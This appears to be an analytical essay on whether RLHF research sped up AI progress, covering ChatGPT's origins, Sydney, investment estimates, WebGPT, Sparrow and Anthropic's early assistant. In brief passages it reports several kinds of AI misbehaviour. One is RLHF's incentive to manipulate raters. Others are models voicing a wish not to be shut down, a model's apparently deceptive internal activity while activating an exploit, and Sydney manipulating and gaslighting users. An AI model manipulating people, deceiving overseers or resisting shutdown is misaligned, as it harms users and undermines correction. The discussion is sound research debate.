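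A related criticism is that RLHF makes models more dangerous than imitation would. Critics cited a post by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, about a fine-tuned model whose answers had lost most of their variety. But OpenAI had trained that model, text-davinci-002, by supervised fine-tuning on good examples, so the post was evidence about imitation. Critics also cited an Anthropic study in which models trained with RLHF expressed a desire not to be shut down, but the study found much the same in large models that had only been pre-trained. Christiano thinks RLHF is probably not more dangerous than imitation when the resulting models are equally useful, though he is uncertain and suspects the differences are small. He agrees that RLHF gives a model an incentive to get high ratings, including by manipulating the people who give them.

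People still disagree about whether anyone can detect deception in a model that appears to behave well. One commenter on Ngo's essay pointed to Anthropic's report on its model Mythos Preview, in which researchers detected internal activity that they associate with concealed or deceptive actions while the model was writing the configuration line that activated an exploit. Another commenter offered to bet $90 against $10 that in thirty years people would agree that no technique of this period had come close to tracking deception reliably.

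### The overhang argument

Christiano's remaining argument is that slowing AI down now makes it speed up later, because it creates an overhang of unused potential, such as spare computing power or abilities that nobody has noticed. Without RLHF, he says, people would underestimate language models for longer and then discover their mistake all at once. He makes the same argument about spending. If the first AI able to transform society costs $10 billion to train, companies will already have made most of the easy increases in spending. If it costs $1 billion, they can still quickly increase their spending tenfold, just when doing so is most dangerous. He wrote that these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of avoiding RLHF, but he did not say that they make acceleration good in itself.

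*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* applies the same reasoning to AI agents. If agents are weak only because few people have invested in or understood them, their unused potential is like dry tinder that somebody will eventually light.

The argument was common enough that AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* listed a version of it among the opinions people held. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argued against this kind of reasoning. It held that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe should regard speeding up public progress towards AGI as obviously bad, and should demand far stronger evidence before making an exception.

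A commenter replied to Conjecture with a rough calculation. Suppose a piece of research makes AI look a year more advanced today. Dangerous AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because growth in computing power and the training of new researchers take time regardless. The world then loses a year of early-stage time and gains half a year of late-stage time. If late-stage time is twice as valuable, because people can study systems that are nearly dangerous, the two cancel out. The commenter thought faster progress had been good on balance until about GPT-3 and was probably bad by 2023. It seemed especially unhelpful to the commenter to delay AI by relying on nobody thinking of RLHF, because people can make up for a missing idea very quickly.

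*Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates two claims in the overhang argument against pausing AI. The first is that most progress on alignment will come from studying models close to superhuman. The second is that AI will rebound so fast after a pause that alignment will be further behind at the same level of capability than it would have been without the pause. The post disputes the second claim, arguing that a side effect of slowing down is rarely larger than the slowdown itself.

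If large advances merely used up progress that was coming anyway, slower periods should follow them. There is a little evidence on whether this happens. A researcher at AI Impacts described preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies, in which a large advance seemed to make no difference to the later percentage rate of progress. The data were few and probably incomplete, and nobody had done careful statistics on them.

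Ngo rejects the overhang argument almost entirely in *What just happened?*. He reasons that things take time, so doing them earlier usually lets people do more later. The argument also needs some limit that will hold AI back afterwards. He complains that safety researchers have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding in turn, each time treating something they had not yet sped up as the limit. Hardware was the best remaining candidate. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would relieve an overhang of computing power. He later heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for chip factories.

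A commenter replied that Ngo had the wrong measure, because the overhang argument is about how fast AI improves at a given level of capability, whatever the date. Governments and alignment researchers can do much more once they have models that are nearly dangerous, so they want as many months as possible at that stage. If AI reaches that stage sooner, less computing power is available, so further progress should be slower. The commenter thought this held even if AI systems were by then improving their own software, since they would have fewer chips to do it with. The exception was that impressive demonstrations might attract more money for hardware.

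### A small model

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that exception. Suppose that what AI can do depends on effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{hardware} \times \text{algorithms}$$

An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing has the same effect as twice the hardware, so we can measure both kinds of progress in doublings and add them. Suppose hardware doubles every year (all the numbers here are invented). Algorithms don't improve until serious work on them begins, then gain four doublings in the first year, three in the second, two in the third, and one a year after that, because people find the easy improvements first. AI becomes capable enough to be really worth studying at ten combined doublings, and dangerous at thirteen.

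If work starts in month 0, the total is 5 doublings after one year, 9 after two and 12 after three. It passes 10 in month 28 and 13 in month 42. If work starts a year later, the total is 1 after the first year, 6 after the second, 10 after the third and 13 after the fourth.

In the second version, success attracts money. Two years after work starts, about as long as it might take to build new factories and data centres, hardware begins to double twice a year.

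| Hardware | Work starts | Worth studying | Dangerous | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | Month 0 | Month 28 | Month 42 | 14 months |
| Fixed trend | Month 12 | Month 36 | Month 48 | 12 months |
| Boom after two years | Month 0 | Month 27 | Month 36 | 9 months |
| Boom after two years | Month 12 | Month 36 | Month 45 | 9 months |

With the fixed trend, starting a year earlier brings danger forward by only six months and adds two months to the period when AI is worth studying, which is the effect Christiano describes. It also removes eight months from the earlier period, so starting earlier helps only if a late month is worth more than four early ones. That could be true. The commenter who did the rough calculation thought that work done close to the danger would be at least ten times as valuable as most of the safety community's work in 2023.

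When investment responds, the early start no longer gives two extra months for study. It still brings danger forward by nine months, so it can't be justified however highly late months are valued. If the boom takes 30 months to arrive instead of 24, the early start leaves 10 months for study and the late start leaves 10½, so starting early both brings danger sooner and leaves less time for study.

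So whether an early start leaves more or less time for study depends mainly on what hardware would have done if the work had started later. One of Ngo's commenters argued that the race for hardware would have begun whenever AI took off, and would have been steeper if it had begun later. If the later boom brings three doublings a year instead of two, the advantage returns to the early start, which leaves nine months against about seven for the late one. The argument also depends on the easy improvements running out. If algorithms gained two doublings a year indefinitely, the fixed trend would leave twelve months for study whenever the work began.

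The real hardware trend does not look very fixed. According to figures Ngo cites, investment in AI made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on equipment and buildings than the world invests in producing oil and gas. But one commenter thought that chip factories were already at capacity, so more money would not bring more chips much sooner. If so, the trend would be closer to fixed, at least for a while.

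Marks, who defends most of Christiano's other reasons, wrote in reply to Ngo's essay that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. Another commenter accepted that having less hardware would slow AI down at the dangerous stage, but thought the attempt to use up the overhang was timed about as badly as possible. AI systems now seem likely to start rapidly improving their own software in the next two or three years, when the commenter also expects investment in hardware to be growing fastest.

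## How much of ChatGPT was due to RLHF, and how much time it cost

If research on RLHF brought dangerous AI closer, most of the effect probably came through ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. UBS analysts could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster in twenty years. In the comments under Christiano's defence of RLHF, Habryka wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and gave it most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano answered that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. They then tried to estimate how much the launch had changed AI investment, and by how many weeks that had sped up AI.

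### What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Taken literally, Habryka's claim is wrong, because OpenAI had also replaced the underlying model. John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that his team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022 and turned out to be good at helping with code. Schulman's team had previously made WebGPT, and one researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". The team had noticed that people who ask a question nearly always want to ask another, so they made WebGPT's successor conversational. They kept web browsing at first but came to care less about it, because the new model already knew so much.

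Christiano thought that the way OpenAI offered the model mattered more than RLHF. Earlier models were mainly for software developers, while ChatGPT was a free web page where anyone could type a question. Most people had not noticed how good GPT-3 was, or how far language models had come since, and they found out all at once. He expected that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

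The people who built ChatGPT mostly described it in similar terms. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those of earlier models, but that it was more accessible and usable. Leike said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. But he also said that OpenAI had made the system more aligned with what people wanted from it, and he mentioned its helpfulness and its chat window together, so his remarks can be cited both for and against crediting RLHF.

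Some of OpenAI's staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. It reached a million users in five days. The staff evidently did not think they had made a great technical leap, which fits Christiano's account. But they had been using these models for months, so they may have been poor judges of what would impress everyone else.

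Some of what human feedback did for ChatGPT depended on the chat format, so the format and the training aren't separate points in favour of Christiano and Habryka respectively. Schulman explained that labellers had found the older models hard to judge because their task was roughly to complete a piece of text in a helpful way, and nobody was sure what that meant. People already had an idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so they gave more consistent feedback on conversations, and the model ended up with a more coherent personality and a better sense of its own limitations.

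### The model with RLHF and the model without

The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which came out two days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT.

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the supervised model with the RLHF model on several tasks. One was to label 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the supervised model got 91.6% right and the RLHF model 87.2%. Without examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the supervised model's, and about the same as the supervised model's with examples. The RLHF model could also write rhyming verse, which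 the supervised model mostly failed to do.

The RLHF model was also long-winded, with outputs about 65% longer than the supervised model's. When Scale asked for one-sentence summaries, the RLHF model's averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the supervised model's. Its shortest had 32 words.

These results resemble the InstructGPT ones. RLHF did little for users who knew how to write a good prompt, but it helped the rest a lot, and they were nearly all of ChatGPT's users. This supports Habryka's argument more than one would expect from the benchmark scores. Christiano, who had seen other comparisons of the two models, called the difference real but modest. One commenter who had spent some time giving the supervised model small, informal Turing tests was unimpressed by its conversation, but tried ChatGPT the day it came out and almost immediately found it much better.

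The two models may have differed in more than the last stage of training. OpenAI warned that it generally used the best data available at the time, so even models trained by the same method could have different data. Scale's tests were small, and Scale was not a neutral judge, since it supplied the human feedback for the RLHF model.

The supervised model had also learned from human ratings, which I think matters more to the argument than any of those complications. OpenAI trained it both on answers written by people and on model-written answers that labellers had rated seven out of seven. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question, a labeller gives one of them top marks, and the developer trains the model to imitate that one. This makes similar answers more likely, much as reinforcement learning would, but without a reward model or PPO. Some people use "RLHF" loosely enough to include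 this method.

So the comparison gives a rough estimate of what PPO added to a model already trained on a good deal of human feedback. Habryka and Christiano were arguing about something closer to what would have happened if nobody had worked on human feedback at all, which the comparison can't show.

### Sydney

A few weeks after their first exchange, Habryka thought he had found a better test. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. Sydney argued with users, tried to manipulate them emotionally, and became vindictive towards people who tried to hack it. Habryka described Sydney as what a company gets from the next best method after RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". Ngo uses Sydney as evidence in the same way, and states as fact that Microsoft had not trained it with RLHF.

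That began as a guess by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. Willison repeated it on 19 February in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* and said it matched some of his own suspicions. Branwen reasoned that Microsoft had less than three months after ChatGPT's launch to prepare its own chatbot, that RLHF is hard to set up quickly, and that OpenAI would not want to share its expensive feedback data. Sydney also repeated itself, as models without reinforcement learning often do.

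Later evidence supported parts of the guess. Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing was using an early version of GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out the model without more training. Jacob Roach of Digital Trends thought the warning had proved right, since Microsoft soon had to limit the number of replies in a session. In early March, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote that its new settings involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models".

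Branwen took all this as confirmation. The evidence is suggestive, but "more training" might not mean RLHF, and Parakhin's remark was about the models in use in March. The writer Gary Marcus guessed instead, in a piece published by Communications of the ACM, that Microsoft had tried to add RLHF from an existing model to a newer one and that it hadn't worked.

Schulman's account makes me doubt that the absence of RLHF would explain much, even if somebody proved it. An early GPT-4 could apparently misbehave with reinforcement learning as well as without it. He told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, in 2022, used everything the company had developed for following instructions, then its flagship work in reinforcement learning. Those versions could be amazing but also "pretty unhinged". They behaved more sensibly after OpenAI mixed in the conversational data.

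Microsoft had also made Sydney a bit provocative on purpose. In Latent Space's *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*, a 2026 interview, Parakhin said his team had worked hard on its personality, because a polite but slightly edgy chatbot draws people in. The first version, tested in India, did not use an OpenAI model, and users there were already complaining that it gaslit them. In 2023 Parakhin had given another explanation for the worst conversations. He said the model lost track of who had said what in long conversations, so after several rude messages from a user it might continue in the user's voice.

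One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself more than text-davinci-002 or Google's early chatbot LaMDA, neither of which had been through RLHF, so it was a poor example of supervised training. Microsoft still kept it running, shortened the conversations, and relaxed the limits as the model improved. Habryka had predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. He may well have been right, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from RLHF and how much from ending conversations after a few messages.

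### Good answers on average, and very bad ones

Habryka's argument doesn't depend on Sydney. Earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said offensive or embarrassing things, and he thought RLHF gave developers much finer control over what a chatbot says than example dialogues could. Another commenter guessed that RLHF and supervised training differ only modestly in how many good answers they produce but more in how well they avoid bad ones, and that bad answers largely determine whether companies release a product.

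A simple calculation shows why most tests could miss this. ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023. Suppose each had one conversation, and that a supervised model says something appalling in one conversation out of 10,000 and an RLHF model in one out of a million (both rates are invented). The supervised model would then produce 1,300 appalling conversations a day and the RLHF model 13. If raters gave each appalling conversation 0 out of 10 and every other conversation 8, the average scores would be 7.9992 and 7.999992. A test on 250 Yelp reviews is far too small to detect that difference.

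Reinforcement learning would plausibly help because it trains the model on its own answers, including bad ones, to which the reward model gives low scores. A model trained only to imitate good conversations can make a small mistake with a real user and end up in a situation its examples never covered. It is then more likely to make another mistake, and the errors can build up.

Christiano was not convinced. He thought supervised examples, if anything, gave developers finer control over behaviour, and that older chatbots had done badly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

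Schulman took a position between them when Patel asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5. He did not think one round of training on human-written answers would have been enough, because a model can't always learn to reproduce what a person would write, however good the writing is. But he said an outsider could have got "pretty close" by having people edit the model's own answers, retraining it on the edited versions and repeating the process several times. He said this would have been far from trivial, and that it looks a bit more like reinforcement learning.

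Schulman's testimony seems to me the most useful in the dispute, because he invented PPO and still thought ChatGPT could nearly have done without it. His alternative needs a lot of human feedback on what the model writes, so it is more than plain imitation. Christiano is probably right that the reinforcement learning was unnecessary, but it doesn't follow that the human feedback was too.

Later experiments with supervised training are broadly consistent with this. In 2021, Google's FLAN project fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 academic datasets rewritten as instructions, and it beat the larger GPT-3 on most tests when neither was given worked examples. But FLAN's data was one of the two academic collections used to train the models that OpenAI's labellers had rated well below InstructGPT, so academic exercises were evidently the wrong thing to imitate.

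LIMA, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues published in 2023, comes closer to the good dialogues Christiano had in mind. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no reinforcement learning. People rated the model's answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. About a fifth of its responses to a set of 30 sensitive requests were unsafe, and the researchers acknowledged that it was less robust than a commercial product. They also used a different base model from OpenAI's and chose their examples in 2023, when people had already seen what a good assistant's answers looked like.

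There is decent evidence that supervised training can match RLHF on a typical question, but nobody has shown that in 2022 it could have matched RLHF at avoiding rare, disastrous answers. I would guess that RLHF was responsible for less than half of ChatGPT's success, mainly because so much else changed at the same time. But anyone who thinks OpenAI would not have dared to release the supervised version can reasonably put the figure much higher.

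### How much computing power fine-tuning was worth

Another way to size up a training method is to ask how much more pre-training would have brought the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here *C* is the computing used to pre-train the model that then gets the improvement, and *C′* is the computing that an otherwise similar model would need to perform as well without it. For InstructGPT, they estimate that the ratio *C′*/*C* is more than 3,900 at following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, with no gain on many others. The ratio was above 5 for most of the techniques they looked at. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt gave a ratio above 26 on one group of tests.

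The gain of 3,900 mostly reflects how little pre-training improves instruction following, and doesn't show that RLHF saved the industry several generations of models. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score by 7 points. If ten times the pre-training adds only 2 points, matching that takes 3.5 tenfold increases, a gain of 10^3.5, or about 3,200. If ten times the pre-training adds 20 points, the same 7-point improvement is a gain of only 10^0.35, or about 2.2, even though the fine-tuning is equally good.

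Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain on one benchmark is not the same as a gain in general usefulness. They have little confidence in any individual estimate because they worked from other people's published results. Their figure also covers all of InstructGPT's fine-tuning, including the training on example answers, so it doesn't show how much RLHF alone contributed.

Fine-tuning kept improving models after ChatGPT. In 2024 Patel told Schulman that the current GPT-4 was rated about a hundred Elo points above the original, which means people would prefer its answers about 64% of the time. Schulman said that most of this gain came from training after pre-training, through more and better data, different kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of releasing a model and learning from its use. He thought it amounted to a pretty good increase in effective computing power. By then, though,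 every large developer was working on these methods for commercial reasons, so early RLHF research accounts for only part of the gain.

### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano thought this was far too high, since people could tell a similar story about GPT-3, OpenAI's existence, Google's early decision not to build very large language models, and many other things. He complained that all these stories together would explain 100,000% of the variation in AI investment.

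He asked Habryka how much total investment there was. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, including what large companies spend internally. He thought this might vary by 50% from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that. Habryka thought this share was reasonable for the most successful AI product yet made.

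At this point much of the disagreement disappeared. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was using such a broad definition of investment. Ten billion dollars is 2% of $500 billion and 5% of $200 billion, and he was happy to accept an increase of 2 to 5%. He also corrected his own complaint about the percentages. Independent influences partly cancel out, because some raise investment while others lower it. If a hundred of them each move it by about $10 billion, the typical combined change is $100 billion rather than $1,000 billion, so many events could be as large as the one Habryka described.

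Christiano guessed that 2 to 5% more investment would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. As a rough check, if progress were proportional to spending, 2 to 5% more money would cut the time needed for a year's progress by 1 to 2.5 weeks. In practice, extra money speeds up progress less than proportionally. Including ChatGPT's other effects, he thought that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

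Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought AGI 8 to 16 weeks closer. He expected much of the new investment to go to companies aiming directly at AGI, and thought each of those dollars would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka added the rest to account for a smaller chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks.

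Christiano's guess of a few days comes from a footnote he added to his original post long afterwards. It covers his own involvement in RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which he thought had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period. This is consistent with a few days, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought this put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

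| Whose estimate | What is missing from the imagined alternative | How much later AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A lasting 2 to 5% of AI investment | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Habryka (implied) | RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | At least 4 to 8 weeks |
| Christiano, later footnote | His own work from 2017 to 2020 | A few days |

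Christiano's few days and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks are estimates of different things, so the gap between them, a factor of twenty or more, doesn't show how much the two men disagree. Christiano's figure is for a single researcher's work over four years, including some work on language models unrelated to RLHF. Habryka's is for a product launch that hundreds of people's work made possible. If ten researchers had each brought AI forward by four days, the total would be nearly six weeks, which is within the range that Habryka's figures imply for RLHF. Both men did estimate the effect of releasing ChatGPT, and those ranges differ by a factor of four to eight.

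The dollar figures are also uncertain. One commenter thought four big companies were more likely to have invested $50 billion in total in 2023 than $50 billion each. At $300,000 per salary and another $600,000 per employee for equipment, $50 billion each would mean that every company had about 55,000 people working on AI, out of workforces of 100,000 to 200,000. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies to the lower figure makes $150 billion, of which ChatGPT's $10 billion would be nearly 7%. Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing how fast it was growing.

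I find Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks hard to reconcile with Christiano's assumption that the public and investors would have become interested in AI when GPT-4 came out, even without ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano is right, ChatGPT brought that interest forward by at most 15 weeks, and AGI by much less, because much of the work on AI did not depend on public excitement. ChatGPT could have brought AGI forward by 16 weeks only if it also changed what happened after people became interested.

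Habryka worried most about the number of companies in the race, and especially that Microsoft and Google, which he considered less careful than the existing AGI companies, would make regulation much harder. A commenter thought they would make it easier, because very large companies often favour rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors can't. The commenter added that a run of startling products might make ordinary people more willing to support regulation. Christiano agreed that new entrants probably mattered more than the weeks lost, but nobody in the exchange tried to estimate how much they mattered.

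### Investment since the launch

The $10 billion that Christiano and Habryka were arguing over in early 2023 now looks small. In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites a figure of 39% for AI investment's share of American economic growth for most of 2025. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so if it grew by 2%, that share would be about $230 billion. This is only the increase in AI investment, in one country, and it is more than twenty times the $10 billion.

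The boom followed GPT-4 and every later model as well as ChatGPT, and it lasted because companies kept finding that larger and better-trained models were worth paying for, so it does not by itself show that Habryka's estimate was too low. Habryka thought that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment more than ChatGPT did. Christiano said that he generally gives more weight to such fundamentals, in AI and in other technologies, while Habryka gives more to chance events.

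The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was already working on putting OpenAI's technology into Bing when OpenAI told it, a few weeks before the launch, that ChatGPT was coming. Some Microsoft employees were afraid ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. So Microsoft would have challenged Google's search engine with a language model in any case. Branwen suspects that the Bing project was fairly ordinary until ChatGPT's success turned it into an emergency. If so, ChatGPT affected the speed and scale of the race between Microsoft and Google more than it affected whether the race happened.

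Even a perfect record of what companies spent would not show how much ChatGPT sped things up. Suppose AI investment doubles every year and reaches $400 billion in some year after the launch. If ChatGPT brought the whole boom forward by two weeks, investment that year would otherwise have been about $390 billion, so the launch added $10 billion. If it brought the boom forward by 15 weeks, investment would otherwise have been about $328 billion, so the launch added $72 billion. A year later both differences are twice as large, though the number of weeks hasn't changed. This is why Christiano wanted to talk about how many dollars had moved how far forward in time. Because observed investment is $400 billion in both cases, enormous spending in 2026 is compatible with his estimate as well as Habryka's.

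## Would others have done it anyway? Three assistants and three withheld results

How many weeks ChatGPT brought AI development forward, if any, depends on how soon another company would have released something similar. By the autumn of 2022, DeepMind and Anthropic had each trained an assistant using human feedback. Researchers at both companies presented this as alignment work, as had the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT's predecessor. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that this undermines the usual justification for building these systems, that someone else would do it otherwise, because that someone else was most likely another group of alignment researchers with the same justification.

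### WebGPT

Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT project at OpenAI, wrote that he wanted to explore ideas for scalable oversight and truthfulness. People can't easily tell whether a long answer to an unfamiliar question is true, so their ratings may teach a model merely to sound right. Hilton's team made the model quote its sources, so labellers had the easier job of checking whether the quotations supported the answer. He later said that most of the project's benefit was practice at aligning models.

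In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues thank Barnes and Christiano for suggesting the project. The team gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser, which it operated by writing one command at a time to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. It then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser, mostly questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. They trained the model to imitate the demonstrations and trained a reward model on the comparisons.

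Their best version used no reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. In 68% of comparisons, labellers preferred its answers to those of a model that only imitated the demonstrations. For a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was 58%, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues also found that carefully tuning the imitating model closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and reinforcement learning, which fits Christiano's view that imitation was nearly as good.

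Labellers preferred answers from the best version of WebGPT to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. But the training gave the model an incentive to pick quotations that labellers would find convincing, even if they didn't represent the evidence fairly. The quotations could also come from very poor sources. When asked whether a wish made while dreaming would come true, WebGPT found a page to support the answer that wishes can come true through the power of thought.

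Ngo correctly reports that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT. Schulman says the team decided that WebGPT's successor should hold conversations, which agrees with Hilton's account. Hilton spent the first half of 2022 on a chat version of WebGPT, which he handed to Schulman when he left for the Alignment Research Center. Ngo is slightly imprecise in saying that RLHF fine-tuning was "already there", because WebGPT's best version didn't use reinforcement learning, though he does credit InstructGPT with some of ChatGPT's techniques.

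Habryka considered WebGPT some of the most accelerating work he had seen. He thought reinforcement learning on the open internet was about the worst direction AI could take, because it rewards a system for acting independently where its actions have lasting effects. Christiano had told the WebGPT team early on that the risk was insignificant. He preferred less intelligent models with more freedom to do useful things over more intelligent models with less freedom. He admitted that the project might have drawn more interest to AI, and he could imagine this making its publication harmful on balance, but he didn't think it was.

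Another commenter pointed out that Facebook's researchers had published a language model with access to a search engine six months before WebGPT. Habryka replied that Facebook's system only fetched documents and added them to the conversation, while WebGPT chose which links to follow. So a company with no particular interest in alignment had built some of WebGPT's abilities first.

### Sparrow

Irving, who had proposed debate as a way of overseeing AI, led the development of Sparrow at DeepMind. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions with evidence from Google Search. The team chose conversation as the task partly to build experience and infrastructure for using conversation to supervise AI. They expected that people would eventually need to talk through difficult judgements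 with AI systems, and gave an example from their own office chat in which one of them misread one of Sparrow's replies, a colleague corrected the mistake, and someone else then noticed a flaw both had missed.

The team started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and wrote 23 rules for it, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Raters sometimes picked the best of several replies. At other times they tried to trick the model into breaking a particular rule and recorded whether they had succeeded. The team trained separate reward models on the preferences and on the rule-breaking, and used both in reinforcement learning.

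When Sparrow gave evidence with a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Raters preferred it to versions that the team had only prompted or fine-tuned on examples. Training raised its bias score on a test of gender stereotypes from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means an even balance and 1 means that the model always favours the stereotype. Glaese and colleagues warn that their rules catch faults visible in a single reply but miss those that appear only across many.

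Ngo says that Sparrow was important for the later development of Gemini, though he gives no details. He also quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, recalling that he had expected RLHF to fail because it "seemed too easy". Hassabis concluded afterwards that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His surprise suggests that DeepMind, though famous for reinforcement learning, might have taken a long time to try RLHF without Irving's team.

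### Anthropic's helpful, honest and harmless assistant

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), made the boldest claim to be doing alignment research. Askell, Bai and colleagues wrote that few researchers had worked directly on aligning general-purpose AI, and that this was excusable when no such AI existed but not now that language models could do so many things. They defined an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless.

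They began simply, with a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The prompt improved the models' scores on tests of the three qualities, and the larger models lost little or no ability. Then they compared two ways of learning to tell good answers from bad ones. Training on comparisons worked much better than imitation where answers vary in quality by degrees, as summaries do. The two methods did about equally well where answers are either right or wrong, such as code that either passes its tests or fails them.

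The full assistant followed four months later. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers talked with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, and the team used these choices to train the reward model to penalise harm. The team retrained the assistant about once a week on new conversations. Crowdworkers preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn that this may not hold for real tasks.

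InstructGPT had lost points on several standard tests, but Anthropic's two largest models did better after RLHF on prompts without worked examples and about as well on prompts with them. The smallest models got much worse. RLHF made models already trained on code better at programming. Bai and colleagues presented these results as good news for alignment, since developers would have little reason to deploy unaligned models. They also wrote that aligned models would probably be more "user-friendly and deployable", so they almost certainly saw the commercial value of the assistant, which became Claude.

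Ngo finds it absurd that Anthropic described building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly. In his view the researchers were inventing natural-language agents so as to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing kind of AI safer. "Inventing" is a bit strong, because Google already had chatbots. Askell and colleagues also thought the work would be useful even if it failed, because if they and others kept failing to align assistants, that would be a persuasive argument for more alignment research and more caution about building larger models. But they mostly succeeded, at least by their own measures, so they never had that argument for caution.

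### Was anyone else close?

Christiano's main example of someone who would have done the work anyway was Schulman. He argued that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, and would obviously have built something as good as RLHF if Christiano's team hadn't. Habryka disagreed because Schulman cared about safety too. He thought Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully to him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial success. Christiano doubted that because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

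Schulman's statements support both sides a little. He confirmed to Patel that he changed his team's direction after GPT-3, and that GPT-2 had not quite convinced him. But in an interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, he credited OpenAI's safety team with the line of research that led to ChatGPT's training. He had seen the team's work on summaries and decided to "jump on the bandwagon". So he did not arrive at the method independently, whatever he might have done without the team's work. He also told Manke that an AI takeover was quite unlikely and that some of the arguments for worrying about current models were far-fetched. Someone with those opinions might have continued a promising project even if it could bring AGI a few weeks closer.

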